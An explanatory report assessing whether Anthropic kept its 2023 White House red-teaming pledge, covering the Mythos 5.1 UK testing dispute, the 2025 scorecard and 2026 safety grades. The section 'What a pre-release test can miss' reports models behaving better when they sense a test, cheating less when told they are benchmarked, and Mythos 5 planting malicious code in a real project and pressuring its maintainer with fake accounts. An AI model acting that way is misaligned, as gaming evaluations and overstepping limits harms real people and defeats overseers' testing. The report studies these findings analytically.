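The dispute over Mythos 5.1 began with a new framework for government review of frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others agreed to at a meeting with officials at the White House on 4 August 2026. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it only from reporting such as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Developers can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible. Several officials run the review instead of a single agency, and the model stays in a high-security environment that may limit even the company's own staff.

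The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a source told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. The benchmarks used to decide which models it covers may be classified. Such a review could be more thorough than anything UK AISI or METR can do, because intelligence agencies have information about weapons and hacking that nobody else has. But if neither the rules nor the results are public, the review adds little evidence that a company has kept a public promise.

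Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. On 9 September the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it to UK AISI while giving similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials worried that American companies were turning protectionist. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported a fear that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

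Anthropic gave no reason for keeping Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing. Its launch announcement said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that this restriction alone does not explain the decision, because UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, which was also limited to selected US organisations.

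A likely explanation is that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to secure American systems before partners got the models. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic declined to comment, though Politico reported that it appeared to have agreed so far.

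The request probably explains the omission, but nobody with direct knowledge has said so on the record. The reports give no date for the request, so it may not have come before 1 September. The British Cabinet Office also told ITPro in September that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim about every new model. Perhaps American officials had finished with that model by then. The omission may instead reflect Anthropic's caution after UK AISI's July test of Mythos 5 went wrong, since Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations by then. This caution would not explain why the institute couldn't run other kinds of test.

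On 12 October the British government said that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Access resumed, and UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

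None of this breaks the pledge, which requires outside experts but doesn't specify which ones. METR and the three hired firms tested the 5.1 model before its release, and American officials may have too. Mythos 5.1's limited release doesn't exempt the model from the pledge, because Fable 5.1 is the same model and went on general sale the same day.

However, UK AISI's absence did make the outside testing more limited. METR tested AI research ability, which is not one of the pledge's five risk areas, so the named outside work that most clearly falls within them is the red-teaming of the cyber safeguards. Contracted firms did this work, and Anthropic published their results in its system card. UK AISI chooses its own questions and often publishes its own findings, so its absence mattered more than the wording of the pledge would suggest.

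### What a pre-release test can miss

A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way once people are using it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. In the institute's tests, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute concluded more broadly that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

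Noticing a test matters only if it changes how the model acts, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that it sometimes does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports an audit of the model's internal workings. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

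One small outside experiment suggests that some models behave better when told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a chance to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, which took only a couple of days, as very tentative. If the result holds up, a clean report from an outside tester will be weaker evidence of good behaviour for the newest models than it was for older ones, however independent the tester is.

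Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cyber test with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI (2026) found no real-world harm and has since tightened its security and monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

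The incident complicates the worry about test awareness, because a model that believed it was in a simulation behaved worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

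## How have outside reviewers judged Anthropic's follow-through?

In July 2024, journalists asked the companies what had resulted from the White House commitments made a year earlier.

### The first anniversary

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues, who later compared their results with hers, report that she found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and investment in safety research. She found less evidence that companies were sharing information, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, or reporting publicly on their models. Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer quoted in the article, thought companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi 2024, in *Hickok*).

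Answers to a journalist are weak evidence, because the company decides what to mention. The same problem affects *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024), which reported in November that the companies said they were working to fulfil their promises.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. On red-teaming, his complaint was that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate, a risk the pledge lists. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

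Grant Fergusson of EPIC objected that even when companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming". This criticism is fair to make of Anthropic's 2023 biology project, because the company withheld the detailed findings. It is less fair to the Claude 3 model card, which had reported test results four months before his comment.

Transformer criticised OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google by name but did not mention Anthropic. The omission counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, though a short article can't examine every signatory.

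### The 2025 scorecard

The most detailed assessment, by Wang and colleagues, relies on documents instead of interviews. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if the researchers found public documentation from the company itself showing that it had done what the indicator described. A zero meant they found too little documentation or none, so it does not show that the company broke its word.

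The reviewers counted only what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls its own score through what it publishes.

Anthropic earned 24 of the 30 points (80%), placing second behind OpenAI (83.3%) and ahead of Google (76.7%). The average was 53.3%. Anthropic received four of its points automatically because they concerned labelling AI-generated images and audio, which Claude did not produce. It lost no points on red-teaming, and the six it missed concerned matters such as privacy, access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public education about AI.

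Anthropic scored three out of three on red-teaming. Only OpenAI matched it, and the average was 35%. The researchers' notes on individual companies show how much weight Anthropic's score deserves.

| Indicator | What a company had to show | Evidence cited for Anthropic | Treatment of other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Work by its own staff on misuse, societal risks and national security | Red-teaming before deployment in those areas | Salesforce refused despite 19 internal exercises, because the areas were unclear |
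| External red-teaming | An organised exercise by outsiders, with a description of what they did | The 2023 biology project and a public red-teaming contest | Scale AI and Stability AI got the point for the contest alone |
| Coverage of risks | Full coverage of the risk areas listed in the pledge | National security; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; trust and safety | Amazon refused for lack of evidence on self-replication and tool use |

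The internal point looks sound. Anthropic deserved the external point too, but the evidence cited for it is weak. The pledge covers "all major public releases", and the researchers quote those words beside the indicator, but their scoring criterion doesn't check whether outside experts were used for every such release. The biology project was a pilot that predated the pledge. Taking part in a public contest is even weaker evidence that a company has a regular system for bringing in independent experts.

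Wang and colleagues scored the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the British and American institutes had tested before release. The rule against outside analysis may have excluded the institutes' joint report. But under a different indicator, on sharing information with government, the researchers themselves credited Anthropic with giving the US institute new models before and after release. That is a much stronger reason to award the external point for this model, though it isn't evidence about earlier models such as Claude 3 Opus.

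The coverage point is easier to dispute. "National security, CBRN, trust and safety" does not obviously include tool use or self-replication, the two areas over which Amazon lost its point. Judging by the evidence they cited, the researchers held Anthropic and Amazon to different standards.

Elsewhere in their notes, however, the reviewers credit Anthropic with publishing results on autonomous replication, cybersecurity, discrimination and stereotype bias for Claude 3.5. They therefore had evidence on most of the listed areas but didn't cite it in the right place. Even so, that evidence doesn't fully support the point, because nothing they cite concerns control of physical systems, which the pledge includes under tool use. A test of whether a model can replicate is also not necessarily red-teaming, since a company can run a fixed set of tasks without anyone trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

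If "full coverage" means every item on the pledge's list, Anthropic should have scored two out of three, which would have tied it with Google overall. If it means some serious work in each of the five areas, the perfect score is defensible. The second reading is closer to the pledge, which asks only for "significant attention" to the areas. But Wang and colleagues chose the stricter wording, and should have applied it to Anthropic as they did to Amazon.

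The study also bears on Anthropic's promise to publish its procedures. Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven points for public reporting, and was one of five to earn the point for reporting the results of adversarial testing. Amazon did not earn that point because it had described its red-teaming methods but not the results.

The researchers are open about the limits of their method:

- Yes-or-no scores lose information, so a thorough programme and a barely adequate one can both earn a point.
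- A company may have kept a commitment without publishing any proof.
- Where the wording was vague, they gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, even if the company's behaviour elsewhere pointed the other way.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fit the commitments better. Anthropic's biology project is consistent with that explanation.

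### The disappearing commitments page

Wang and colleagues specifically praised Anthropic for having a web page that listed its voluntary commitments and matched them to what it had done. They recommended that other major AI companies do something similar, but made clear that having such a page didn't prove Anthropic had met any particular standard.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

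Anthropic probably restored the pledge to the page within a few months of its reported removal. The company keeps an archived copy of the page, labelled January–June 2025, which lists the White House commitments fourth among eight sets. The copy is marked as last updated in November 2024, but at least some of the text is later, because it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic launched in February 2025. The copy therefore dates either from the few weeks between that launch and the reported removal, or from after the removal. The later date is more likely, because that period was longer and an archive for a half-year would normally preserve the last version. Without a capture date, though, the copy does not prove that Anthropic restored the list.

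It is harder to tell whether Anthropic still lists the pledge. In the version Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026, labels under each section list the related commitments, and none mentions the 2023 pledge. But the labels in the archived copy also left it out, even though the list at the end of that copy included it. The 2026 labels do include another set of Biden-era promises, on image-based sexual abuse, so Anthropic has not removed every reference to that administration's agreements.

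The page still describes internal and external red-teaming, but the labels beneath that section refer to other agreements, including the G7's code of conduct and the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The page also lists red-teaming among several techniques that Anthropic "may employ", which is weaker than the pledge.

Anthropic continued red-teaming throughout 2025, but the episode made the company harder to hold to account. There was no official monitoring, so a company's own page was one of the few places where the public could compare its promises with its actions. The study's praise also reflects only evidence collected up to two months before the removal was reported.

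### Safety grades in 2026

The main assessments published in 2026 grade Anthropic's approach to safety as a whole, so they bear on the pledge only in places.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for a new edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), using mainly public information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces the index. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic and four others completed. Axios covered the new edition on 7 July 2026 in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

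The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Anthropic's grades in individual areas ranged from a B+ for information sharing to a D+ for existential safety, according to the institute's two-page summary. Neither of those two grades is much evidence about red-teaming. The existential safety grade mostly depends on whether a company has a credible plan for keeping far more capable systems under control, and a company could red-team every model it releases without having such a plan.

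Risk assessment, the area closest to the pledge, was the only one of the six that Anthropic did not lead. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first there because of its broader set of evaluations and "diverse engagement with external testing". This suggests that Anthropic's external testing, which earned full marks in the 2025 study, was no longer clearly the best in the industry. It doesn't mean that Anthropic failed to use outside testers, and the pledge doesn't require a company to have more of them than its competitors. The reviewers made this judgement before Anthropic disclosed its testing incidents and before it left UK AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1.

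The "retreat" in the Axios headline refers to commitments to pause development if models became too dangerous, not to the red-teaming pledge. Reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping those commitments. Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the index, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that an earlier version of the RSP had promised a unilateral pause once a model crossed certain thresholds. Under the newest version, she said, Anthropic would consider such a pause only if its competitors did the same.

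That is a serious criticism of the RSP, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic broke the White House pledge, which did not include a promise to pause. The criticism is indirectly relevant to the pledge because red-teaming does less good if a company has not committed to act on what it finds.

Krishan also reports that the panel said none of the nine companies runs human uplift trials. That would be strong evidence of thin testing on biological weapons if it were true, but as worded it conflicts with trials that Anthropic has reported. The panel may have meant something narrower, such as trials of actual laboratory work or trials run by independent researchers.

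The index's low grades also partly reflect the reviewers' views. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel less worried about loss of control might have given higher grades overall. This affects the comparison between companies less, since the same reviewers graded all nine, although Mistral complained that the approach penalises developers who release their models openly.

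The harshest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). The signatories object to what Anthropic is trying to build, and someone could agree with them completely and still think the company had its models tested as it promised in 2023.
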